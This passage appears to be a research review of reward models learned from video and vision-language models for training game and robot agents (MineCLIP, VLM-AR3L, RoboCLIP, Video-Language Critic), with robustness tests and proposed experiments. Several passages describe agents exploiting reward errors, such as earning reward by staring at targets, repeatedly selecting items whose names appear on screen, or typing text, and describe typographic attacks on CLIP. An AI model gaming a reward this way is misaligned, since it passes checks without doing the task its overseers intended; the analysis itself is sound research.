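Every Minecraft agent in the retest saw the game through MineCLIP's frozen image encoder, including the agents trained on other rewards. The best of them milked a cow in 95 per cent of episodes, so the encoder must preserve enough information about simulator frames for an agent to find a cow, approach it and use the bucket. The failure probably occurs later, when MineCLIP combines the frames and compares them with the sentence, or when the program turns the result into a reward.

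### Training a reward model during play

The method that produced this agent does not use human footage to train its reward model. It extends an earlier one by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*. Both have a general vision-language model compare frames from the agent's own play, then train a small reward model on the answers. In VLM-AR3L, the process works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the game, and the program stores its frames in a replay buffer.
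2. For every 1,000 steps, the program draws 50 pairs of frames from the buffer and asks Gemini which frame better achieves the goal. Gemini can also answer that it is unsure or sees no difference.
3. The program trains an absolute reward model, which scores a single frame, and a relative reward model, which compares two.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of both rewards. Its new frames go into the buffer, and the process repeats.

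The absolute model gives each frame a score r. Training fits the scores to the labels with the formula

P(A is better than B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If frame A scores 2 points higher than frame B, the predicted probability that A is better is 88 per cent. As in contrastive training, only differences between scores matter.

The relative model compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier and estimates the probability that the current one is better. It then repeats the comparison with the frames swapped. The relative reward is 1 if both comparisons favour the current frame with a probability above 0.52, -1 if both favour the earlier frame, and 0 otherwise. The final reward weights the absolute and relative parts equally.

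Wang and colleagues use only an absolute model. They ask the labelling model to describe and compare the images before it gives a label, and they discard pairs for which it gives no preference. Whenever they update the reward model, they recompute the rewards of all stored experience so the agent doesn't learn from outdated rewards.

In tests on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer with a robot arm and folding a cloth, the method did better on every task than CLIP's cosine similarity and than a version in which the labelling model rated each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, the reward learned from ratings stayed at zero throughout a successful run, probably because most of the ratings were zero. Comparing two images can still show which of two nearly closed drawers is slightly further open.

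VLM-AR3L adds the relative model because absolute scores can change as the agent finds new states. When the same expert run was scored with reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 steps into training, the absolute rewards differed substantially. Some tasks also have no sensible absolute score. For example, an agent that has to keep moving clockwise around a ring is never closer to the goal at one point than at another.

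Here are the success rates in per cent when both methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label Minecraft frames:

| Task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Milk a cow | 50 | 95 | 38 |
| Shear a sheep | 47 | 70 | 67 |
| Hunt a cow | 29 | 52 | 58 |

RL-VLM-F's results varied by 22 to 38 points between runs, so the size of VLM-AR3L's advantage over it is uncertain. Neither method used a success reward, yet VLM-AR3L did about as well as training with the success reward alone on the spider task and much better on the other three tasks.

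### From an unfamiliar agent to an unfamiliar picture

Training the reward model on the replay buffer almost automatically removes the shift between its training data and the agent's frames, because both have the same brightness, overlays and camera movements. The buffer also contains the agent's failures, which human footage rarely shows. As the agent changes, new kinds of frames enter the training data, which does not happen with a frozen MineCLIP.

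The agent can still exploit a mistake for a while before the labels begin to correct it, because VLM-AR3L samples uniformly from a buffer that holds 500,000 entries. If the agent discovers a way to earn a false positive reward when the buffer is full, 10,000 steps of this behaviour make up only 2 per cent of the entries, so about two of the 100 frames in the next 50 pairs would show it.

The labels come from a model trained on other people's images and text, so part of the domain shift moves from the reward model to the labelling model. For the robot tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent so that the object would stand out, and moved the camera to put the object near the centre. These changes resemble the VPT team's work on brightness and menus, except that they were made to suit a labelling model. Wang and colleagues also replaced Gemini-Pro with GPT-4V for cloth folding, because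 Gemini-Pro did poorly on that task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong on 18 to 24 per cent of the Minecraft pairs in the retest. If such errors are random, they do limited damage, because the better frame still scores higher. For example, if one label in five is wrong regardless of what the images show, the reward model learns to favour the better frame with a probability of 0.8, a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But if Gemini consistently picks frames with a large cow in the centre, even when the agent is only standing next to it, the reward model learns that bias too, and more labels reinforce it.

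Errors are also more common when the two images are similar. When Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the simulator's true reward, accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the images. During play, the relative model compares frames only 16 steps apart, or 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's normal rate. If its training pairs come from random points in the buffer, most of them show larger differences than these frames do.

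A single frame also can't show whether the agent is approaching a cow or backing away from it. The VLM-AR3L researchers compare single frames because they consider current models less reliable with several images or video. The relative reward partly makes up for the missing motion. It gives the agent nothing for standing still, much like the DELTA formula that Fan and colleagues used for static objects. The agent can still get the absolute half of the reward by staring.

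The choice of labelling model can matter as much as the choice of method. Replacing Gemini with the smaller MiniCPM-o 2.6 reduced the success rate for milking from 95 to 43 per cent. With Phi-3.5, also a small model, the rate was 81 per cent, even though Phi-3.5 had labelled 90 per cent of the milking pairs correctly, compared with Gemini's 78.

Other researchers have changed the kind of feedback or how they use it. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to absolute ratings, but of whole stretches of behaviour, and adds measures against noisy labels and uneven numbers of good and bad examples. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Both still depend on the labelling model's judgement. If that model labels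 the task a success while a robot arm is still picking up the nut, as in Gumbsch and colleagues' experiment, new frames from the agent won't correct the error.

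## Tests that change one thing at a time: camera motion, on-screen text and frame spacing

MineCLIP did well in 2022 and badly in the 2026 retest, but the reward, tasks and training procedure all differed, so the results can't show how much a jerky camera or closely spaced frames hurt its performance. A more direct method is to alter one property of a set of videos and measure how much worse a model does on the altered copies. Researchers have often tested video-language models this way, but usually on finding clips or answering questions rather than on whether their scores would make good rewards.

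### Camera movement

In *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2022) tested several contrastive models that resemble MineCLIP. They measured how often each model ranked the right clip for a caption near the top among 1,000 short clips. They then disturbed every clip in the same way, for example by shifting or rotating the picture, and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of its original retrieval rate that each model kept, averaged over types and severities of disturbance.

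| Model | Camera | Blur | Noise | Frame timing and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-NCE | 78 | 59 | 24 | 88 |
| VideoCLIP | 84 | 61 | 22 | 95 |
| FIT | 97 | 79 | 81 | 103 |

MIL-NCE and VideoCLIP were trained on HowTo100M, a large collection of narrated how-to videos, so their training closely resembled MineCLIP's. RoboCLIP, a later robotics system, used MIL-NCE's video network to compute its reward.

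Adding the same amount to every clip's score would not change the ranking, so the 22 per cent that MIL-NCE lost must come from changes that differ between clips. FIT lost almost nothing. It encodes a few separate frames with a transformer that splits each frame into patches, as MineCLIP's image encoder does, while the other two use a convolutional network. FIT was also trained on different data, so its design may not be why it lost so little.

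MineCLIP's softmax reward makes the opposite comparison, one clip against several sentences. In *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary CLIP in this direction and found that it ranked the right sentence first for 26.5 per cent of clean clips and 11.8 per cent of clips with severe motion blur, although the two figures may come from CLIP models of different sizes. They attribute such losses to "hubs", a few sentences that become the best match for many unrelated clips once something disturbs the video. In a softmax reward, a hub among the negative prompts would suppress the reward whatever the agent did. If the task sentence were the hub, the agent would receive a high reward for almost any behaviour.

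The proposed remedy lowers the scores of sentences that have matched many recent clips and adjusts a few of the encoder's parameters as new clips arrive. It raised CLIP's result to 26.1 per cent under motion blur and to 35.4 per cent on clean clips, so it did more than correct for blur. The method suits a search engine better than a reward model, because an agent that has learned to shear sheep produces many clips that correctly match "shear a sheep", and the method would lower that sentence's score.

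Models that answer questions in words, like the one that labels frames for VLM-AR3L, also perform worse when the camera moves. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, He, Boo and Yoon (2026) took about 9,000 videos of drone flights and indoor scenes, with 51,000 questions about them, and added bad weather, poor lighting, obstructions or camera shake. They simulated the shake by shifting, zooming and rotating the picture. They also developed a training method called ROVA, which makes a disturbed copy of each training video and has the model answer the same question about both versions. ROVA rewards the model for correct answers and for reasoning about the disturbed copy as it did about the clean one. It skips examples that are easy for the model and postpones those that are still too hard.

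The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean video | Camera shake | Camera shake, after ROVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51 | 34 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-13B | 53 | 39 | 52 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 46 | 32 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 50 | not trained |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62 | 54 | not trained |

Camera shake lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 17 points, and training with ROVA recovered 13 of them. However, the ROVA paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. After training, this model averages 47 per cent over all four kinds of disturbance in the main results, but 53 per cent in a comparison of training costs.

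Much of the benefit did not depend on training on camera shake. He and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-13B with only weather and obstructions, and it scored 52.9 per cent under camera shake. A version trained with weather and shake scored 53.3 per cent, and one trained with random masks of a fixed shape scored 45.4 per cent. If reward models respond the same way, their developers may not have to anticipate every difference between YouTube videos and an agent's screen.

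Recognising how the camera moves is a separate ability from staying accurate on shaky video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether people and models could identify which of six camera motions a video showed. People were right 98 per cent of the time, while eight models scored between 13.7 and 24.3 per cent, where chance is 16.7 per cent. A model this poor at recognising camera motion could easily mistake the camera turning for an animal moving.

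These disturbances all alter finished videos, so they can shift the picture but can't show what was outside the frame. When a Minecraft agent turns 60 degrees, most of the scene changes and the sheep may disappear. The measured losses therefore don't estimate how Fan and colleagues' agent affected MineCLIP's scores.

A model's performance under artificial disturbances can also be a poor guide to its performance under real ones. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on videos with artificial rain, darkness, motion blur and other faults, though not camera movement. The models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points. One model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B under artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, but did worse in all four conditions when the footage was real. Training on artificial examples still raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the real footage from 76.7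 to 81.1 per cent.

### Words in the picture

CLIP can classify a sheep as a cow if the word "cow" is written across it. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, Goh and colleagues discovered in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever the label names. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The effect depends on certain attention heads, which pass information between parts of a picture, in the later layers of the image encoder. These heads carry information from patches that contain writing into the final embedding, moving it towards sentences that contain the written word.

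*SCAM* (2025) measured the effect with photographs of the same scenes with and without a misleading word, plus versions with the word added by computer. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent. Switching off the attention heads that read text partly fixes this. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that doing so improved CLIP's accuracy by up to 22 per cent on images with misleading words and reduced it by less than 1 per cent on ordinary ones.

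On-screen text also misleads video models that answer questions, some much more than others. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, drew false statements over every frame of a video and then asked multiple-choice questions with four options. On videos from one of their three sources, Gemini-3.1-Pro still answered 72.8 per cent correctly and Qwen3-VL-30B 27.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On another source, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 15.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the text must have steered it towards wrong answers.

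CLIP probably acquired this bias from its training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that about half of the images in LAION-2B, a widely used collection of captioned web images, contained writing, and that about 30 per cent of the caption words also appeared in the images. The researchers then trained new CLIP models on different selections of the image-caption pairs. Training on captions that repeat the text in the image readily produced the bias and made the models worse at matching images with descriptions.

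Narrated videos with burned-in captions could teach a video-text model the same shortcut. Suppose a training batch contains five clips of sheep, each paired with a different sentence about sheep, and one clip shows its sentence as a subtitle. Because all five clips show sheep, the model needs the subtitle to match that clip to its sentence. Contrastive training rewards whatever separates the right sentence from the wrong ones, so it would favour using on-screen text over the rest of the image. This is an inference from still images, since none of these studies tested narrated video. MineCLIP also starts from CLIP's weights, so it may have inherited some of this reliance on text before it was trained on any subtitles.

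An agent's screen has no subtitles, so a model that relies on them would have less information when it scores the agent. Other text could cause false positive rewards. Minecraft briefly displays an item's name when the player selects it, and an agent might earn reward for repeatedly selecting its shears. Such small letters are probably hard to read at MineCLIP's low resolution, but a desktop screen is full of legible text, and an agent with a keyboard can type more.

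### Faster, slower and shuffled frames

MineCLIP's agent probably supplies frames 10 to 20 times closer together in time than those in its training clips. Schiappa and colleagues' closest test was to slow playback, which also makes neighbouring frames more alike, and this made little difference to retrieval. Freezing the picture at random moments and shuffling frames within short segments also had little effect. Shuffling whole segments did hurt retrieval on long cooking videos, because it moved footage away from the caption that described it.

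They conclude that the models match objects and scenes more than actions. The retrieval task partly explains this, because a model can often use the objects alone to pick the right clip out of 1,000. A reward model, however, has to distinguish between actions that involve the same objects.

Zhang and colleagues report that CLIP's result fell from 26.5 to 22.8 per cent when they trimmed videos and rearranged the pieces. Their program appears to simply average CLIP's frame embeddings, and if so, the change in order can't have caused the drop. The trimming may have removed useful footage, or the figures may again come from different models.

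Question-answering models gain something from extra frames when the answer depends on a brief event. *Moment-Video* (2026) varied the number of frames per second and measured accuracy in per cent:

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 26.9 | not given | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | not given | 27.1 |

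At one frame per second, a short event can fall between two frames. The Gemini models stopped improving beyond five or eight frames per second. Missing frames were not the main problem for the open models. Two people checked 300 examples at eight frames per second and judged that at least 278 contained enough evidence to answer, but the open models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of these correctly.

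*Time Blindness* (2025) went further by using videos whose content is visible only in how the frames change. People recognised more than 95 per cent of them at 20 to 30 frames per second and none at one frame per second. Every model scored zero at every frame rate, and training on 1,100 such videos didn't help. The videos are deliberately unnatural, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary footage, where single frames contain plenty of information.

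If MineCLIP behaves like these models, close frame spacing harms it more by leaving out most of the action than by changing the time between frames. However, its attention version can respond to frame order, and none of these studies tested it with different frame spacings.

### An experiment with replayed episodes

Huang and colleagues reversed clips to test frame order, and Shen and colleagues pasted in overlays to test a model that rates video quality. None of the studies described so far changed only the overlays, field of view, brightness, camera smoothing or frame spacing of an agent's clips and then compared a video-text reward model's scores with true progress. An experiment on all five factors could start without any new training.

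The researchers would record agents at several stages of training, from random behaviour to reliable success, and include known failures such as staring at the sky. They would also record people playing in the same simulator, so that the picture stays the same and only the behaviour differs. At every step, the program would save the positions of the player, the animals and the camera, and a measure of progress, such as the distance to the sheep or whether the agent has sheared it. The program could then redraw the same episode in a different form. The results from *GRAPE-Bench* are a reason to redraw episodes in the game itself wherever possible, instead of applying a filter to finished frames.

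| Factor | Versions to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays | none, a logo, a webcam picture, a caption naming the task, a caption naming another task | the scene underneath |
| Field of view | 70 degrees, as in VPT, and 90 | position and direction of the camera |
| Brightness | 0, the game's default, and 2, as in VPT | everything else in the picture |
| Camera smoothing | the agent's own turns and the same turns spread over several steps | movements of the player and animals |
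| Frame spacing | 16 frames covering 0.8, 4, 8 or 16 seconds | the last frame |

Smoothing the camera motion and widening the frame spacing can change a clip's content as well as its look. Smoothing can keep a sheep in view that the original turn would have lost, so the comparison should use only moments when both versions show the sheep. Wider spacing lengthens the window, which then includes earlier events. Shuffling the frames within each window would help separate the effect of frame order from the effect of the added content.

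The frozen reward model would score every version. Let s₀ be a clip's original score, s₁ its score after the change, and D = s₁ − s₀. If clip A shows more progress than clip B and originally scores higher, the change reverses their order when

D(B) − D(A) > s₀(A) − s₀(B)

The main result would be how often this happens, measured separately for the cosine and softmax rewards. The researchers should also report how often a clip without the target outscores one that shows success. Because neighbouring windows share most of their frames, they must calculate the margin of error from differences between episodes, not from the number of windows.

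The factors also need to be tested together, because two changes can lower performance more than their separate effects suggest. Schiappa and colleagues found that FIT kept all of its retrieval rate when they added an irrelevant phrase to the captions and 98 per cent when they compressed the images, but only 89 per cent when they did both. Two versions of each of the five factors give 32 combinations, and testing them all is feasible because the agents don't have to play again.

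Replays can't reveal errors that an agent would find only by searching for reward, so the last step would be to train new agents with the changes that caused the most reversals. The reward model would receive the altered frames and the policy the originals, so any difference in what the agents learned would come from the reward.

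## RoboCLIP and Video-Language Critic: scoring robots with models trained on other actors

A MineCLIP agent plays the same game as the YouTube players in its reward model's training videos. The domain gap may be wider for a robot reward model, because the people in its training footage have different bodies from the robot and work in different rooms, in front of different cameras. RoboCLIP scores robots with a model trained on videos of people. Video-Language Critic, in its hardest test, trains on videos of robots in laboratories and scores a robot in a simulator.

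### How RoboCLIP scores an episode

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a pretrained video-text model called S3D without further training. S3D applies its filters first within each frame and then across frames, so its output can depend on motion. It was trained on HowTo100M, about a hundred million short clips from narrated how-to videos. The clips show people doing everyday activities and contain no robot manipulation.

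The clips vary widely in actor, camera angle, lighting and background. Sontakke and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on such variety learns to represent only the activity, so it should also work for robots. Contrastive training gives some reason to expect this. If people open drawers in thousands of different kitchens, the wallpaper doesn't help the model pick the sentence about opening a drawer, so training gives it little weight.

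This argument applies only to what varies in the footage. People in how-to videos usually know what they are doing, so skill varies little across the clips. Even the insensitivity to the camera is incomplete, since retrieval with the same video network got worse when Schiappa and colleagues disturbed the camera.

RoboCLIP scores a whole episode of 128 steps at once. The program keeps 32 evenly spaced frames, the number S3D expects, and turns them into an embedding z_v. The task is either a sentence or a demonstration video, with the embedding z_d. The reward is

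r = z_d · z_v at the last step, and 0 at every earlier step

A robot can't collect this reward repeatedly by keeping an object in view, as a MineCLIP agent can. But the training algorithm has to determine which of the 128 actions led to the single reward.

Keeping 32 frames matches the number of frames in S3D's training clips, but not necessarily their pace. If the robot presses a button at step 40 and the episode continues, 22 of the 32 frames show what it does afterwards. A short clip of a person pressing a button would probably show much less of what happens after the press.

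RoboCLIP's policy receives the positions of the robot and the objects instead of images. Domain shift in the images can therefore affect only the reward, which makes RoboCLIP a cleaner test than MineCLIP, whose agent also used the model's image encoder to process its observations.

### Demonstrations from the robot's environment and from elsewhere

Sontakke and colleagues first checked S3D's scores on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They recorded ten videos of varying quality for each of four tasks, including closing a green drawer and pushing a red button. For each task, they measured how well the videos' true rewards correlated with S3D's similarity scores for each of the four task sentences. The correct sentence gave the highest correlation for every task, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries, so S3D picked up something relevant in the simulated videos.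 The test is weaker evidence of how closely the scores follow success, because with ten videos, two unrelated scores have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about 40 per cent of the time.

RoboCLIP then trained agents to close a drawer, close a door and press a button, using only a sentence for each task. The agents completed the tasks and earned more than double the true task reward of agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from a demonstration. The sentence for the door was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks like one, and someone who had never seen the simulator would be unlikely to have chosen that wording.

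RoboCLIP tested demonstrations from the robot's own environment in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. It used one video for each of three tasks, involving a kettle, a sliding cabinet and a hinged cabinet. RoboCLIP's agents solved all three, while agents trained with GAIL and AIRL generally didn't touch the objects. RoboCLIP's agents also copied the style of the demonstrations. In the hinged-cabinet video, the arm twirled its wrist. The agent twirled too, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

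Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that S3D may not represent this kitchen meaningfully, but they think it still encodes the motion. The demonstration and the agent's video show the same robot in the same kitchen, so most differences from human footage affect both embeddings. The result shows that S3D can compare two robot videos, but it is much weaker evidence that what S3D learned about human activities applies to robots.

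The demonstrations from outside the environment test this more directly. They were stock animations of a hand pushing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. In the matching Meta-World tasks, RoboCLIP's agents earned two to three times the task reward of agents trained with GAIL and AIRL. The paper describes all the methods as using the same demonstration, but GAIL and AIRL need the positions of the robot and objects, which these videos don't contain. Those two methods must have learned from something else, so the size of RoboCLIP's advantage is hard to interpret.

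A robot can also earn a higher task reward without finishing the task. When the reward was similarity to a sentence or to a demonstration from outside the environment, such as a human video, the robot sometimes approached the object in harder tasks but failed to complete them. Fine-tuning on one robot demonstration that included the actions raised the task reward by about 200 per cent and turned these partial successes into complete ones.

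### What the ablations and stated limits add

One demonstration gave a better reward than two or four. Adding up the robot video's similarities to several demonstrations is the same as comparing it with the sum of their embeddings, and that sum need not resemble the embedding of any successful run.

Sontakke and colleagues also tried ordinary CLIP, which gave no useful signal. They attribute this to CLIP's lack of information about motion. But CLIP received only the last image of the episode and a sentence, while the main version compared a whole video with a demonstration. CLIP was also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of motion.

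A further experiment suggests that demonstrations carry information the sentences lack. The researchers took the embedding of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the text embedding for the button and added the one for a drawer. An agent rewarded for similarity to the resulting embedding did better at closing a drawer than one rewarded for similarity to a sentence.

The most important limitation is that the researchers used the true task reward to choose which agent to report. They trained for a fixed number of steps with the learned score as the only reward, then picked the saved agent that did best on the true reward. They note that this reward is unavailable in the real world, where a person would have to monitor progress to decide when to stop training. They also found that later training on the true reward was sometimes unstable, possibly because S3D's scores are so small in comparison.

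### Poorer results in later comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with RL-VLM-F, which learns from a vision-language model's preferences between images. RoboCLIP performed poorly on all three Meta-World tasks they tried. They used the original RoboCLIP code, and two RoboCLIP authors also worked on RL-VLM-F, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the result. However, the conditions differed considerably from those in the original RoboCLIP experiments.

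| | Original tests with sentences | RL-VLM-F comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | close a drawer, close a door, press a button | open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole |
| Training algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Camera | no change reported | moved to put the object near the centre |
| Start | no change reported | gripper close to the object |
| Measure | task reward | success rate |

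Wang and colleagues left out demonstration videos because their method didn't use any, and they note that RoboCLIP works best with such videos. The tasks may also explain some of the difference. All three original tasks end with a push against something that can move only one way, while the later ones require the robot to pull a handle or steer a loose object. Moving the camera shouldn't have mattered if S3D were insensitive to camera position, but nobody reports a run that changed only the camera.

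*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* retests the same three tasks. Similarity scores, including RoboCLIP's, gave useful signals to the agents, whose success rates nevertheless often fluctuated during training.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, tested RoboCLIP's scores directly on 17 Meta-World tasks. Three members of the team had also worked on RoboCLIP. In successful runs, the correlation between RoboCLIP's score and elapsed time was 0.01, and on real robots it was 0.04. This test is somewhat unfair, since RoboCLIP scores only complete episodes. In a fairer test, RoboCLIP's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful runs of the same task had no correlation with the true order (0.00).

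Some later results labeled RoboCLIP come from models that were not trained on HowTo100M. For example, the RoboCLIP baseline in *MVR* (2026) uses a different video model, ViCLIP, and a different training algorithm from the original.

### Video-Language Critic and the ranking of moments

A contrastive model may score a robot reaching for a drawer as highly as one that has opened it. The same weakness may have kept MineCLIP's agents at a distance from their targets. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by also training the model on the order of moments within a video.

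Video-Language Critic takes 12 frames spread evenly over the video. CLIP's encoders process the frames and the sentence, and a transformer combines their outputs into a score S for the video up to each frame. MineCLIP and S3D instead compare separate embeddings of the video and the text. In 19 test scenes, Video-Language Critic scored the correct grasp above incorrect ones 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a similar version with separate embeddings.

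For N videos vᵢ with captions cᵢ, the training loss is

L = L_contrastive + (α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, S(vᵢ up to frame t, cᵢ) − S(vᵢ up to frame t+1, cᵢ))

The second part is the temporal ranking objective, which penalises every drop in the score during a successful video. If the scores at four successive frames are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the only penalty is for the drop from 0.5 to 0.4. With a weight of α = 33, accuracy on the 19 scenes rose from 80 to 88 per cent. The uncertainty is about 5 points, and the researchers chose the weight using these same scenes, so the true gain could be smaller.

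The ranking loss doesn't penalize a score that stays flat or one that rises steadily whatever the robot does, so the contrastive loss has to tie the rise to the task. Alakuijala and colleagues added failed robot clips to the contrastive loss as negative examples, but left them out of the ranking loss.

During agent training, the program subtracts the episode's first score from all later ones. This removes any shift that adds the same amount to every score, such as one caused by the simulator looking different from the training footage. The agent also receives a success reward with a weight of 50, compared with 1 for the learned score. As with MineCLIP in 2022, the experiments test whether the learned score helps when added to a success signal, not whether it can replace one.

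### Other robots' footage or the simulator's own

Alakuijala and colleagues trained one version on the 698,000 episodes with written descriptions in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. They trained another on 3,600 Meta-World videos, 2,000 of successful attempts and 1,600 of failed ones, covering all 50 Meta-World tasks. They tested both on 25 Meta-World tasks that agents can reliably learn from a hand-written reward. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured at the point in training where an agent using the hand-written reward has solved each task.

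| Tasks | Success reward only | With model trained on other robots | With model trained on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier tasks | 53 | 54 | 65 |
| 13 harder tasks | 62 | 72 | 91 |
| All 25 | 58 | 63 | 78 |

The rates for the easier tasks are lower partly because they were measured earlier in training. Footage of other robots added 5 points overall, with an uncertainty of about 4 points on each average. Footage from Meta-World added 20 points, although there was nearly 200 times less of it. Some of this advantage may come from seeing the same tasks or from the failed clips, rather than from the simulator's matching appearance.

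Agents learned on average 2.1 times as fast with the model trained on other robots as with the success reward alone, counting only tasks they solved with both rewards. On three tasks, they learned six or seven times as fast. If 2.1 is an ordinary average, the gain on the remaining tasks averaged at most about 1.5 times. Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that the model misrepresented a few tasks.

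The training footage also included some videos of the target robot. Meta-World simulates a robot called Sawyer, which appears in 0.33 per cent of the Open X-Embodiment videos. That is about 2,300 videos, more than the number of successful Meta-World videos in the other version's training set. They show the real robot in real rooms, so there is still a shift from real to simulated video.

To test the model on new tasks in the same simulator, the researchers trained it on 40 Meta-World tasks and used it on six others. Adding its reward raised success from 41 per cent with the success reward alone to 72 per cent. A RoboCLIP model fine-tuned on the same videos reached 50 ± 12 per cent, so fine-tuning on video from the simulator was not enough to make RoboCLIP a reliable reward.

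A separate evaluation that involved no agent training supports the same conclusion. Each model had to pick the one successful run out of six. The fine-tuned RoboCLIP was right 46 per cent of the time on average and Video-Language Critic 80 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. But in two of the 12 tests RoboCLIP chose the successful run only 4 per cent of the time, so it must have been consistently biased towards failed runs.

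The researchers also tested robustness to visual changes by lowering the simulator's brightness setting from 0.3 to 0.01 and adding random noise to the images. As in RoboCLIP, the policy received positions instead of images, so the change affected only the reward model's input. It somewhat affected learning in two of six tasks and had no effect in the other four. Training the reward model on randomly altered images may have made it more robust. Because brightness and noise changed together, it is unclear which one affected learning in the two tasks.

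### A score that follows experts but misjudges learners

Zhang and colleagues later trained Video-Language Critic on just five expert demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks. On successful runs of new tasks, the correlation between its score and elapsed time was 0.64. When its scores were used to rank failed, nearly successful and successful runs, the rank correlation was −0.18, which means the order tended to be wrong. All these videos came from the same simulator, so unfamiliar rendering can't explain the difference, but the agents' failures were unlike anything in the demonstrations.

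This test shows that the ranking objective, trained on experts alone, can produce a score that follows a competent run well but is useless for a beginner. On a real robot, an hour of training with this reward raised the success rate only from 8 to 10 per cent. Because the test used far less data than the original and, unlike the original, no failed clips, it doesn't show that the full model has the same fault.

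Zhang and colleagues also varied the training data for their own reward model, which predicts how much of a task a robot has completed. They trained it partly on videos that run forwards and then backwards, so a successful grasp is followed by something like dropping the object. Both columns give rank correlations on new Meta-World tasks.

| Training data | Score and time in successful runs | Order of failed, nearly successful and successful runs |
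|---|---|---|
| Other robots and Meta-World | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Meta-World only (100 demonstrations) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Other robots only (about 356,000 videos) | 0.77 | 0.18 |

A model trained on footage of other robots could follow a successful run in an unfamiliar simulator. It needed the 100 demonstrations from that simulator to tell an agent's failures from its successes, even though its training had already included reversed videos. Tests on successful demonstrations alone would have shown almost no difference between the first version of the model and the last.

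### Why robot footage can't stand in for human footage

RoboCLIP scored a simulated robot using a model trained on videos of people, while Video-Language Critic trained its model on recordings of robots and used it to score a different, simulated robot. Video-Language Critic's twofold gain in learning speed therefore supports reusing robot recordings on a new robot, but it doesn't show that human footage would be enough. Alakuijala and colleagues suggest learning from human videos as future work.

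Human and robot footage differ in more than the appearance of hands and grippers. Robot recordings usually keep the workspace in view throughout an attempt, while how-to videos can cut to a close-up, skip a slow part or show the narrator's face. A person may also open a drawer in a second, while a robot moves slowly and corrects its aim. Sampling 12 frames across the whole video removes much of the difference in overall speed, but it can't recover a movement that an editor has cut.

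The demonstrators in both kinds of footage are usually competent, which is a problem because it leaves few failures to train on. Robot researchers can easily record failures, as Alakuijala and colleagues did by replacing many of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. How-to videos rarely include failed attempts, and a narrator who shows one may describe the correct method at the same time.

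The two kinds of footage also differ in how closely they start and end with the described action. A successful robot episode ends when the robot has done what the caption describes, so it makes sense to train the score to rise until the last frame. A narrated clip about opening a drawer may end while the person is still reaching for it, or begin after it is open. On such clips, the temporal ranking objective would reward whatever happened to come last. Someone would have to mark where each action begins and succeeds before using the objective on human footage.

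## Adapt2Reward and PROGRESSOR: correcting a reward learned from human video

Something-Something-V2 contains 220,837 crowd-sourced clips of people performing 174 kinds of simple action, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. Each clip has a label for its action, so a reward model doesn't have to learn from the loosely matched narration of how-to videos. But the clips still show human hands, and they rarely include failed attempts.

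RoboCLIP scored robots without correcting for either problem. Adapt2Reward trains its reward model on robot failures before an agent uses it, and PROGRESSOR lowers the scores of the agent's own frames while the agent is learning.

### DVD: human clips and a little robot video

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) had already combined human and robot video in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*. They trained a classifier called DVD to estimate the probability that two videos show the same task. DVD computes a reward by comparing the robot's video with a human video of the task, so it needs no text.

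Each training example consists of two videos, a and a′, of one task and a video b of another. If R is the estimated probability, the loss is

L = −log R(a, a′) − log(1 − R(a, b))

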